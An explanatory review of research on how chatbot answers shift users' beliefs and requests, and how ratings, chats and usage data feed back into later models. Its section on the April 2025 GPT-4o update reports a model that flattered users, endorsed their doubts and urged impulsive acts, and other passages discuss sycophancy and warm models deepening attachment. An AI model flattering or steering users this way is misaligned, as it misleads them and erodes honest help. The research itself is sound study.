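*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* tested how chatbot-style answers affect people's views. Each of 304 US adults read 24 statements, half factual claims and half opinions, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely each was to be true or how much they agreed with it. They then read a short AI answer and rated the statement again. The answers ranged in detail from one fact and one source to at least two of each with statistics. Their tone was hedged (with phrases such as "I'm not sure"), neutral, or emphatic (with words such as "undoubtedly").

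On factual claims, where the AI was always right, the share of people's verdicts that matched the AI's rose from 63% to 80%. On opinions, the AI took the participant's side half the time and the opposite side the other half, and agreement with the AI rose from 50% to 65%. People reconsidering on their own can't alone explain the rise on opinions, because that would have moved them away from the AI's side as often as towards it.

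Neutral answers moved people 15.6 points towards the AI's side on average, emphatic ones 13.2 points and hedged ones 10.6. More detail added about 4 points. Detail and a neutral tone also made people more likely to switch sides altogether, but an emphatic tone had no clear advantage over hedging in causing such switches. The neutral tone, the most persuasive in this experiment, was also the model's default, since its answers contained no hedges unless the researchers asked for them.

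People who started with a strong view changed it less. In 19% of cases people moved away from the AI's side, but some of them had misread which side it was on. The figure is 12% when based on the side they thought the AI had taken. The researchers chose the AI's side, whereas real chatbots tend to be sycophantic, so they may more often strengthen a view than overturn it.

A shift on a scale is still a long way from a settled belief. Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026), in *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, set out what would have to happen in between. They define belief offloading as relying on something outside oneself, here an AI system, to form, keep or revise a belief. It has three conditions:

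- **Uptake:** the person adopts the belief at least partly because of what the AI produced.
- **Formation:** they reason from it or act on it.
- **Integration:** the belief persists and guides them in other situations.

In one example, someone asks a chatbot how to raise a problem with their partner. If the chatbot only helps with the phrasing, the user has delegated a writing task. But if it also says that the partner's behaviour was inconsiderate, the user might start an argument because of that comment, and later make decisions about the relationship based on the belief that their partner doesn't respect them. The user may feel that this belief is entirely their own.

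Guingrich and colleagues offer a framework but no experiment, so their paper doesn't show how often this happens. Uptake is hard to establish outside a laboratory because it depends on what the person would have believed without the AI. Someone who was already angry with their partner might have reached the same conclusion alone. The framework is useful for identifying what a measurement leaves out. Researchers can detect uptake by asking people to rate a belief just before and just after reading an answer, but those ratings don't show whether people act on the belief or still hold it a month later.

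### How long the changes last

| Change | Evidence | How long researchers followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording, in individuals | Yakura and colleagues' picture game | One session, after a three-minute break |
| Wording, in a population | Yakura and colleagues' podcasts | More than three years, with some words still up in April 2026 |
| Judgement | Glickman and Sharot's experiments | One session |
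| Belief | *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* | Immediately after each answer |

Changes in belief can last longer than the table suggests. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024, cited by Yakura and colleagues) reported in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* that conversations with a chatbot led to a lasting fall in belief in conspiracy theories. But those conversations were designed to change people's minds, and the effect of a passing remark in an answer about something else may fade much sooner. Glickman and Sharot say that how long their effect lasts is an open question.

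The podcast figures cover years, but they track a changing group of speakers who kept encountering AI text throughout. Usage across the population could stay high even if each person's habit faded within days, as long as new exposure kept renewing it. If a model stopped using a word, short-lived habits would disappear soon afterward, while lasting ones would remain in speech and writing that developers could collect to train later models.

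## Do people's requests to AI change as a result?

People's new habits reach later models partly through published text, but more directly through requests. AI can change the subject or wording of a request in three ways. First, it can propose the next request, as when someone asks a chatbot for a dinner recipe and accepts its offer to write a shopping list too. Second, experience with AI can change how people ask. After a few weeks, the same person may find that "lentils, 20 minutes" works as well as a full sentence. Third, a belief that AI helped form outside the chat can change what people want. If an article written with AI help persuades this person to give up meat, they may start asking for vegan recipes.

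Chat records contain a good deal of evidence on how AI suggestions and users' experience with AI affect what people ask for. No published study appears to have tracked whether a person's requests change after AI changes one of their beliefs, which makes this the least tested link in the loop.

### Requests the model suggests

Chatbot answers often end with a question or an offer to do more. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how often people take these up. They recruited 300 ChatGPT users who obtained their chat histories under the European Union's data protection law and donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 turns (one user message and one reply) from December 2022 to January 2026. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify whether each user's next message went along with a suggestion at the end of the previous reply. They left out conversations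 with only one turn because these have no next message.

| | Share of turns | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| User followed a suggestion (at least once, for conversations) | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| Model made a suggestion, user did not follow | 24.6% | 30.2% |
| No suggestion | 57.1% | 39.7% |

When the model did make a suggestion, users followed it 43% of the time (18.3 ÷ 42.9).

Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 11% of conversations contained at least one suggestion that the user followed. Afterwards the share rose to almost 50%. This doesn't show that people became four times as willing to follow suggestions, because the model also made them more often. Longer conversations may also have contributed, since each extra turn is another chance to follow a suggestion. If a user follows a suggestion on one turn in ten, the chance of at least one followed suggestion is 27% in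 a three-turn conversation and 47% in a six-turn one. Conversations with followed suggestions did get longer after GPT-4o, though the suggestions may themselves have kept people talking.

"Following" also covers more than accepting a new idea. If a user asks for help with a tax calculation and then gives their income when the chatbot asks for it, the turn counts as followed, although the user's goal hasn't changed. Even when the chatbot proposes something new, the user might have asked for it anyway. GPT-4o's labels also add some error, since it was right about steering 75% of the time on 50 conversations that people checked by hand. For these reasons, 18.3% is probably well above the share of turns in which the model changed what somebody asked for.

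Users followed at least one of the chatbot's suggestions in 42% of conversations where they treated it as a companion, 34% where they treated it as an assistant and 25% where they treated it as an adviser. Personal conversations may leave more room for the model's suggestions to set the direction, while someone who wants specific advice already has a question in mind.

The donors also brought a wider range of subjects to ChatGPT over time, and more sensitive ones. Karnam and colleagues compared conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o:

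| Subject | Change in share of conversations, GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Role play | +186% |
| Health | +33% |
| Mental health | +19% |
| Mathematics | −36% |
| Programming | −52% |
| Job search | −52% |

The researchers measured range with Shannon diversity, an index that rises when a person covers more subjects or divides their conversations more evenly among them. The average rose from about 1.0 in May 2024 to 1.7 by mid-2025. If the index was calculated with natural logarithms, as is common, that is like going from 2.7 equally frequent subjects to 5.5. The share of donors who disclosed personal data rose from 60–70% to over 90%.

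The data don't link these shifts to the model's suggestions. GPT-4o also introduced voice conversations, in which people treated ChatGPT as a companion on 35% of turns, compared with 14% in other formats. Heavier use could explain part of the wider range, since the index tends to rise with the number of conversations it covers. The donors also started using ChatGPT at different times, so the early months include only the early adopters.

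The donors were not typical users either. Karnam and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and accepted only those with at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days. Sixty-one percent were men and 63% were under 35. But people wrote most of these messages before they knew a researcher would read them, which is an advantage over chats from services that ask users in advance to share them. People with embarrassing histories could still decline to donate.

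### Habits learned from experience

Chatbot users keep bringing new kinds of task but soon settle into a few ways of phrasing their requests. Zhu and colleagues used data that separates the task in each opening message from the reusable wording around it. In "please write a program that sorts names", the program is the task and "please" is part of the wording. They counted a task or phrasing as new when it differed enough from all of that user's earlier ones. Regular users steadily added about two new kinds of task every three sessions, while new phrasings became rare within a handful of sessions. The researchers' fitted curves imply that by the 20th session an average regular user had tried about 14 kinds of task but only three or four ways of asking.

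Phrasing differed more between users than between one user's successive messages, and the differences between users did not shrink with practice. If people develop different habits, these may partly cancel out in the pool of requests that a developer collects.

The finding that early wording recurs 5 to 50 times more often is good evidence that people are consistent, but much weaker evidence that their first sessions made them so. People who wrote "please" in one of their first five sessions used it in 29% of later sessions, compared with 2.5% for everyone else. That could mean that the first sessions formed a habit, or just that polite people are polite throughout. Zhu and colleagues tried to separate the two explanations with a statistical model that gives each user a baseline tendency to use the word. But because each user either did or did not write "please" early on, the model cannot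 reliably distinguish a habit they formed with the chatbot from one they already had. Even the letter "b", which the researchers included as a check, was 2.2 times as likely to recur.

The switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 is more informative, because the same people used a different model. Among 246 people who used both, the first GPT-4 messages differed more from their last GPT-3.5 messages than those last messages differed from each other. Zhu and colleagues interpret this as a return to exploration. But a jump from one settled style to another would produce the same result, and these users chose when to switch, perhaps because they had new kinds of work to do. Still, the result suggests that a new model can disrupt habits that persist through months of ordinary use.

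People also don't automatically match the chatbot's manner. In the donated histories, the share of ChatGPT's messages with human-like features, such as "I am glad", rose from about 30% in mid-2024 to around 60%. The share of user messages that addressed it like a person, for instance with "you" or a greeting, stayed between 20% and 30%. Karnam and colleagues counted different features for ChatGPT and users, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but if users had a strong tendency to copy the chatbot, their share should have risen somewhat.

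Other changes in wording appear over longer periods. *How to Do Things with Prompts* (Šekrst and Karlić, 2026) compared 1,000 English prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025, all from ChatGPT conversations that users had shared publicly. The share of prompts for a task that named the action fell from 62.9% to 48.0%, the largest change in the study. "Translate this to English" names the action, while "to English" or a pasted block of code with no instruction leaves it implicit. Politeness markers such as "please" also became rarer, falling from 16.2% to 10.9% of requests.

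Very little of the drop came from the 2025 sample having more prompts from later in conversations, when people can leave more unsaid. With the 2023 mix of opening and later prompts, the 2025 figure would have been 48.9% instead of 48.0%. Among opening prompts alone, the share that named the action fell by 12.2 points. With fewer than 300 opening prompts from each year, the true fall could be from about 4 to 20 points.

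Šekrst and Karlić suggest that users have learned how much a model can infer without being told. This would be a clear case of AI output changing requests, with people dropping words that the answers had shown to be unnecessary. However, the two samples contain different people, and the number of ChatGPT users grew enormously between 2023 and 2025. They acknowledge that the design can't show whether existing users changed how they write prompts or new users simply write them differently. A small sample of prompts associated with r/ChatGPT, a forum where enthusiasts discuss how to write prompts, showed the opposite trends.

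### New users or changed users?

An average can move a long way without anyone changing. Take a chatbot with 1,000 users who leave the action implicit in 30% of their requests. A year later, 1,000 new people have joined who do so in 60% of theirs:

| | Users in year 1 | Implicit requests | Users in year 2 | Implicit requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original users | 1,000 | 30% | 1,000 | 30% |
| New users | 0 | – | 1,000 | 60% |
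| Everyone | 1,000 | 30% | 2,000 | 45% |

If everyone sends the same number of requests, the average rises by 15 points, about as much as in Šekrst and Karlić's study, even though nobody has changed their habits. The average could also stay at 30% when habits do change, for example if all 1,000 original users moved up to 40% and the newcomers started at 20%.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) separated the two effects using conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a chatbot built into a search engine, from April to September 2024. They randomly sampled conversations from each day to see how the average changed. They also followed 11,905 people from what was probably their first conversation, excluding anyone who had used Copilot in the previous three months.

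The average request to Copilot changed considerably. Simple factual look-ups fell from 62% of tasks to 49%, while requests to write text rose from 6% to 12%. Across all the measures, the population shifted about three times as much as individual users did. Individuals' sentences, for example, became 6% to 10% longer. Most of the change came from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson found that among people who had used Copilot on one to four days, those who joined later already behaved like the new average.

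Comparing experienced users with beginners is also misleading. People who became frequent Copilot users were already sending longer messages and bringing more complex tasks in their first conversations. Someone who saw only their later conversations might conclude that practice had made them more sophisticated. Zhu and colleagues similarly found that people who varied their phrasing more in their first few sessions kept using the service for longer. The users who remain after a year are therefore a selected group, and would differ from beginners even if none of them had learned anything.

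One difference people bring to AI is their education. In *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025) asked 937 US adults to research an assigned topic with ChatGPT in November 2024. Only 19.1% used any of eight recommended techniques, such as giving the model a role or asking it to reason step by step, and they were more often highly educated than those who used none. If a chatbot spreads from graduates to the wider public, these techniques will become rarer in its records even if no graduate stops using them.

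The Copilot study doesn't rule out individual learning. It covered six months and measured fairly coarse features, such as sentence length and type of task, so it could have missed people dropping a verb or a "please". An average over individuals can also hide changes in opposite directions. Some of the study's results conflict with those from other services. Copilot users pursued 10% to 30% fewer kinds of task and subject in the last quarter of their histories than in the first, but the ChatGPT donors' range grew, as did that of less active users of WildChat, a public collection of chats from a free service. The donors may have had more reason to try new things than a Copilot user in the summer of 2024, because their chatbot gained new abilities over several years.

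Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most closely resembled Copilot's heaviest users, and that the collection contains many automated requests. The researchers could identify people only by a scrambled version of their internet address, so two people can be counted as one, or one person as two. Zhu and colleagues used WildChat data, so their exact figures may not apply to casual users. But the stability they found holds up, because Copilot's users, whom Microsoft identified through logins and cookies, were just as consistent in their habits.

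A change in the mix of users still matters for the loop, because a developer who trains on pooled requests gets the new average whatever caused it. But it is weaker evidence that AI output changed anyone's requests. Before they first used the service, newcomers may have learned different ways of asking from friends, news articles or another company's chatbot. A single service's records can't show that learning, so its effects would look like a difference between people.

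### Requests that follow from changed beliefs

To test whether changed beliefs alter requests, researchers would have to use AI output to change a belief in a randomly chosen group, then record what its members later choose to ask AI about. Existing studies each cover part of this.

In *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, Leung and Urminsky (2025) asked 768 people for their views on six topics, including caffeine and nuclear energy, and then for a search term they would use to learn more. Someone who thinks caffeine is harmful might type "caffeine health risks". A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis rated which way each term leaned. Terms leaned towards people's existing beliefs on all six topics, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. When another group chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, the correlation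 was 0.34. Only 8% of that group said they had worded the search to confirm what they thought, so most of this bias was probably unintentional.

Real searches show the same pattern. Between the 2020 US presidential election and the inauguration, people in states with a higher Republican vote were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the same phrases about Biden. The correlation across states was 0.53, which can't be compared directly with the figures for individuals because averaging over a state removes much of the variation between people.

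The researchers didn't change anyone's belief before the search, so something else could explain both the belief and the wording. For example, a heart condition might make someone both worry about caffeine and search for its risks. If the whole correlation were causal, a shift of one standard deviation in belief would move the wording by 0.13 to 0.34 standard deviations. The true effect could be larger, since a rating of a single search term is a crude measure of what someone wants to know.

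In another of their experiments, people stated their view on caffeine, searched Google in their own words and stated their view again. Their earlier view strongly predicted the later one, but the lean of the search term accounted for only about 7% of that relationship. Much of the rest may be people continuing to think what they thought before. Wording had larger effects when the researchers assigned people opposite search terms. When people wrote their own terms on the six topics, the share that were one-sided ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus.

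Beliefs about AI itself can affect whether someone makes a request at all. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to discuss it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other, regardless of their choice. Afterwards, people who had talked to the AI rated it as more supportive and less judgemental than they had expected. Of this group, 70.1% said they would choose AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

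Most of the gap of almost 25 points appears to come from people who warmed to human strangers after finding them much less judgemental than they had feared, rather than from the AI chat making people want more AI. Judging by the group sizes in the paper's statistical tests, about 68% of those who talked to the AI had chosen AI to begin with, and that share hardly changed. In the other group, the share choosing AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Some people who had first chosen a human did switch to AI after the AI chat, but others moved the opposite way.

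In a four-week trial of 981 people that Shi and colleagues ran with OpenAI, daily ChatGPT conversations shifted people's preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal. This is better evidence of a lasting change than a question asked straight after a chat. But the trial measured whom people said they would choose, so it doesn't show whether they took more personal problems to ChatGPT afterwards.

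Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied the AI's behaviour instead. They adjusted the internal workings of one language model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned each of 2,028 UK adults to one of them. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Yet people who had used the warmer versions felt sadder when conversations ended and intended more strongly to seek AI companionship in future.

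So the AI's behaviour changed what people intended to ask for, even as they enjoyed it less. We don't know whether they acted on those intentions. Someone who feels drawn to a companion but finds it less and less engaging might keep using it or give it up.

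## How do requests and ratings shape later models?

People's requests and reactions complete the loop only if they affect a later model. They can do so through ratings, conversations, text people publish on the web, and product usage statistics. Company documents confirm that developers train on ratings, conversations and web text, but contain little about how much each affects the model, so the strength of this link must mostly be inferred.

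### Ratings

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT's models first learn to imitate good answers from people or existing models. OpenAI then trains them with reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. A thumbs-up can therefore affect the answers everyone gets from the next version.

Rating a response can also make the whole conversation available for training. When a Claude user clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, Anthropic stores the conversation for up to five years and may train models on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, if users send feedback, Google may use it and their last 24 hours of chats to improve its AI, even if they have turned off the use of their chats for training.

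People who click to rate responses may not be typical users. Ratings also come only from people who chose that chatbot, so if political groups prefer different chatbots, each chatbot's ratings could overrepresent the groups that prefer it. None of these documents gives the weight of user ratings in a current model.

### Conversations

All three companies may train on ordinary consumer chats. The table draws on Google's October 2026 terms, Anthropic's current help page and OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* (updated March 2026).

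| | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Anthropic (Claude) | Google (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chats | May train on them unless the user opts out | May train on them if the user allows it | May train on them unless the user turns off "Keep activity" |
| Private mode | Does not train on Temporary Chats | Does not train on Incognito chats | Does not train on temporary chats |
| Business customers | Does not train on their data by default | Has separate commercial terms | May apply different terms to work and school accounts |

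Anthropic may use conversations flagged for a safety review to train its safeguards models, even if the user has opted out of training. Google's settings don't stop the company from anonymising chats and using the data to improve its services.

Anthropic's current rules on training models with users' chats date from 2025. In *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), the company presented the change as giving users a choice, which existing users had to make by 8 October to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats for five years if users agree to the training and for 30 days if they don't. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, calls the change a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the policy lets Anthropic use chats unless people turn the setting off. Users who later change their minds can keep their chats out of future training,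 but not out of models that Anthropic has already trained (Anthropic, *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*).

OpenAI confirms that it trains ChatGPT on conversations but doesn't disclose how many it uses or how it selects them. Google gives more detail on one method, in which human reviewers read a subset of chats, judge the answers and suggest better ones, which the company uses to improve later responses. With this method, users choose the topics and reviewers supply the answers, so a change in what people ask for can affect what a model gets better at without changing the opinions it expresses.

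### Web text

Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* lists several sources of training data, including publicly available internet text, licensed data, material from users and paid workers, and chats that users allow the company to use. AI text is well documented on the web, including in Common Crawl, which developers use for pre-training.

The effect of AI on text that people write themselves is harder to establish. If podcasters who have said "meticulous" more often since ChatGPT's release also write it more often, the word reaches developers in human-written sentences, which AI detectors should not flag. This is a reasonable inference from the evidence on speech, but nobody outside the companies can trace such a word into a particular model. Developers also filter and reweight web text before training, which could weaken or strengthen the effect.

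### Usage statistics

Before releasing a model, OpenAI runs an A/B test. It gives the model to a small number of users and compares their ratings, choices between pairs of answers and usage patterns with those for the existing model. Google says it compiles usage metrics to tailor its product to users.

Usage statistics can affect a model without entering its training data. Suppose a company has five candidate models that differ only in friendliness, and people return most often to the friendliest. If the company releases that one, the public gets a friendlier chatbot, much as if training had rewarded friendliness. OpenAI documents using such statistics to decide which models to release. They plausibly also guide what developers train for next, but that is an inference.

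### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings and usage tests together shaped an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled out to ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback and of the chatbot's memory of a user, and fresher data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy, because it can favour agreeable answers.

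An example with invented scores shows how a new reward can do this. The last two columns give the total when the primary signal counts for 80% and when it counts for 60%, with user approval making up the rest.

| | Primary score | User approval | Total at 80/20 | Total at 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid answer | 8 | 5 | 7.4 | 6.8 |
| Flattering answer | 6 | 9 | 6.6 | 7.2 |

At 80/20 training favours the candid answer, and at 60/40 the flattering one, although nobody's opinion of either answer has changed.

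OpenAI's checks before the launch missed the problem. Its standard tests looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, and OpenAI decided to launch. OpenAI had used user approval as a reward in training and then used it again as evidence that the training had worked, so the A/B test was poorly suited to catching excessive agreeableness.

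OpenAI watched early reactions over the weekend and changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. It later promised to treat such problems as reasons to block a launch.

Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, considered any use of thumbs-up data risky because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong. OpenAI still considers this feedback useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

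The episode is good evidence that user reactions can change how a model treats hundreds of millions of people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of the thumbs data alone, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report a test with only that reward removed. It is also little evidence about how AI changes what people think or want, since people may have liked flattery just as much before they had ever used a chatbot. For the full loop, flattering answers would have had to make users want more flattery. Instead, users complained within days, and their complaints helped to reverse the behavior that thumbs ratings had encouraged.

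### When retraining settles

In their theory of performative prediction, in which a model changes the data for its own retraining, Perdomo and colleagues write the retraining rule as:

θₜ₊₁ = argmin over θ of E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

- **θ** stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. θₜ is the version now in use and θₜ₊₁ the next one.
- **Z** is one piece of data, such as a request and the user's rating of the answer.
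- **D(θₜ)** is the distribution of data that arises while version θₜ is in use.
- **ℓ(Z; θ)** is the loss, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ does on Z.
- **E** is the average over the data, and **argmin** picks the θ that makes this average smallest.

In words, the developer releases a model, collects the data that result, and fits the next model to them as well as possible. A model is *performatively stable* if this procedure gives the same model back. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges on a single stable model, from any starting point, if

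ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model's parameters. The loss must be bowl-shaped, and γ is its minimum curvature. A high γ means the bowl has steep sides, so a shift in the data moves its lowest point only a little. β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change. After retraining, the difference between two versions of a model is at most εβ/γ times what it was before. The condition keeps this factor, and so the loop gain, below 1.

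Their example is a coin whose bias depends on the prediction. Suppose it would land heads 70% of the time if nobody made a prediction, and each percentage point by which the predicted chance of heads exceeds 50% raises the true chance by a quarter of a point, a gain of 0.25. A model trained on flips made without a prediction predicts 70%, which raises the true rate to 75%. The next model predicts 75%, which raises it to 76.25%, and with repeated retraining the rate settles at about 76.7%.

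A stable model isn't necessarily the most accurate one. In this example, a model that predicted 90% would push the true rate up to 80%. Its prediction would be 10 points too high, but its average squared error would be 0.170, compared with 0.179 for the stable model, because the outcome is easier to predict when its true rate is 80%. A system can reduce its errors by making its subject more predictable. Ordinary retraining doesn't optimize for this effect, because each round treats the latest data as fixed.

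Retraining can fail when the condition doesn't hold. In an extreme case, the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least 0.5, and 1 whenever it predicts less. Each new model is fitted to the outcomes the last one produced, so the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If the data change without sudden jumps as the predictions change, a stable model exists however strong the influence is, but finding it can be very hard. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) cites a proof that this task belongs to a class of problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently in general.

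Hardt is more optimistic about strong influence. In one of his examples, a platform predicts how long people will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently, which makes people watch them longer. Watch time also depends on a video's quality, which the prediction doesn't affect. If the loop had a gain of 2, the penalty Hardt suggests on large predictions would cut the gain to 0.4 by shrinking the result of each round. The predicted watch times would then be too low, but the ranking of the videos would follow their quality.

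This argument depends on a stable signal in the data, one that the model doesn't influence. Video quality is a reasonable candidate, but people's taste in chatbot answers is a worse one if earlier answers helped form it.

The original theorem also doesn't cover language models, because a neural network's loss isn't convex in its parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its parameters. Even so, we can't yet use the theory to predict whether the loop will settle, because there appears to be no published estimate of ε for a chatbot.

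### When requests move on

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same model always produces the same data, no matter when a company releases it. In practice, new users arrive and habits change, so a model trained on last year's requests may handle this year's poorly.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, measured how much this matters, using English requests that WildChat collected between April 2023 and May 2024. They took three small models and trained each on requests from one period, group of users or place, together with the answers OpenAI's models had given. They then tested each model on requests from a later period, another group or another place. For comparison, they trained the same small model on requests that matched the test, and GPT-4o judged which of the two versions followed the user's instructions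 better.

In the table, a similarity of 1 would mean the training and test requests had the same distribution. Random samples from the whole collection scored 0.96.

| Difference between training and test | Similarity of requests | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Across all 192 set-ups, the mismatched models lost an average of 73% of their comparisons, but the drop in performance from being out of date was fairly small. It tended to grow with the delay.

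The design of the tests probably partly explains why a change of user group did so much more damage than a change of month, even though the requests of different groups were slightly more alike than those of different months. In the tests over time, the opponent trained on all months up to the test month, so both models had learned from similar requests. In the other tests, the opponent trained only on the group or place in question.

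The study shows that the choice of training requests can strongly affect which users a small model serves well. The effect would probably be weaker for a leading chatbot, which is trained on far more varied data. The study does not show that AI changed anyone's requests, since a new mix of users could produce the same shift, as it largely did in the Copilot records. Still, the study gives developers a reason to keep training on recent requests.

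### Model collapse and the loop through people

A feedback loop can also occur without changing what people think. In 2024, Shumailov and colleagues reported model collapse, in which models trained on the output of earlier models get worse. One symptom is that rare material disappears. If a phrase occurs in one document in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 documents will miss it 37% of the time. A model trained on a sample without the phrase may never write it, and then later models can't learn it from that model's output.

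Later work found that human text can prevent this. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) showed that models can remain stable if developers add AI text to their existing data instead of replacing that data. Hardt calculated that keeping all the old text slows recovery. When half of each round's new text is human, a model trained only on the new text halves its distance from human usage every round. If the old text is kept, the distance after 10,000 rounds is still about a tenth of what it was after 100. A developer who trains only on new text can even let the human share shrink, provided it shrinks slowly, for instance from a half to a third to a quarter.

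Qiu and colleagues distinguish model collapse from the loop they study, in which AI output changes what people prefer and developers then train on those preferences. The two loops need different remedies. A developer who removed all AI text from the training data would prevent collapse, but people whose views or vocabulary had changed would still pass those changes on through their own writing and ratings. The second loop also needn't make a model visibly worse, because the model could keep writing fluent and varied text while it and its users drifted in the same direction.

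*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines the two processes. In its model, simulated users pick their favourites from a generator's output, the developer retrains the generator on those picks, and the users' tastes move towards what the new version produces. The researchers tested this on an image generator that made ten kinds of picture. When it trained only on the picks of users who liked aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. With users who liked cats, the generator moved towards cats. When 90% of the training images in each round were real photographs, evenly divided among the ten kinds, all ten stayed about equally common whatever the users had liked at first. When only 50% were real, the four kinds that the researchers tracked fell to between 6% and 8% each.

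The simulation is better evidence about selection than about changes in users' tastes. Tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output in each round, and other rates of drift led to the same kind of lock-in. Users whose tastes never changed would probably have narrowed the output too. Wei and colleagues also proved that enough real data always leads to one stable outcome. At the settings they used, however, their formula guarantees this only if fewer than about one training image in ten billion is generated. The proof therefore doesn't cover the stability with 10% generated images, which is an experimental result from one set of simulated users.

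The real photographs kept the generator stable because they were the same in every round, whereas new human writing can change with its writers.

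## What happens when the loop runs inside one conversation?

The fastest version of the loop runs inside one conversation and needs no retraining:

1. A user writes something that reveals a view, such as "I think my boss wants me gone".
2. The message joins the model's context, the text it works from when it writes a reply.
3. The reply leans towards the view, perhaps by listing signs that a boss wants to get rid of someone.
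4. The user recognises a few of the signs, feels surer and starts the next message from there.

Anything in the context can affect every later reply. Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, point out that telling a model to ignore earlier text doesn't delete that text. When a chatbot calculates how much weight to give each earlier word, the weight is always above zero, though it may be tiny. Most of the paper is a case study of one of the two researchers, which is weak evidence, but the point about ignored text follows from the mathematics. Starting a new conversation clears the context, unless the chatbot carries over a memory of the user.

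*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a way to measure how much a model leans toward a user's beliefs. Researchers ask the model the same questions twice, and the second time they add a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is Sydney" to a question about Australia's capital. Any extra errors come from the added belief.

Users also adapt to the model. *Characterizing the spiral*, a clinical review by Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), cites an analysis of 1,319 conversations with GPT-4o. The model adjusted to the user's style mainly in response to the first message, while users moved towards the model's style gradually.

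### Who moves further, the person or the model?

*Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Caliskan and colleagues, 2025) measured changes of opinion in both people and a chatbot. The researchers gave each of 266 US adults a topic from a list of 50, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Participants rated their agreement, and the researchers then instructed GPT-4o to argue the opposite side. One randomly chosen group only read a statement against their view. A second group debated with the chatbot for at least ten minutes, and a third did the same with a version that had their personal details and earlier answers. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement again, and the researchers had the model rate its own position in light of the conversation.

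| Group | People analysed | Average change in the person's rating | Average change in the model's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a statement | 83 | 0.75 | – |
| Standard chatbot | 84 | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Personalised chatbot | 82 | 0.93 | 1.48 |

(Ratings are on a five-point scale, and changes in either direction count. The paper gives a total of 259 people analysed, but its groups add up to 249.)

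The chatbots changed their positions more than people did. People who only read a statement changed their ratings almost as much as those who debated a chatbot, so most of the change would probably have happened without a debate. The extra 0.12 and 0.18 points in the chatbot groups could easily be chance. The standard chatbot typically moved from firm opposition to near neutral, halving its distance from the user from 3.5 points to 1.7. The personalised version moved slightly more, though that difference could also be chance.

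Individual debates varied around these averages. The model did most of the moving in 89 of the 166, but in 36 the person moved further and closed most of the gap.

The quality of the user's argument seems to have had little effect on whether the model shifted. It shifted after 41% of messages that contained a logical argument and after 40% of those with a personal story or an emotional appeal. Participants also underestimated how far the model had moved. Their own ratings showed the gap narrowing by 29% of the scale, while the researchers' measure showed 44%.

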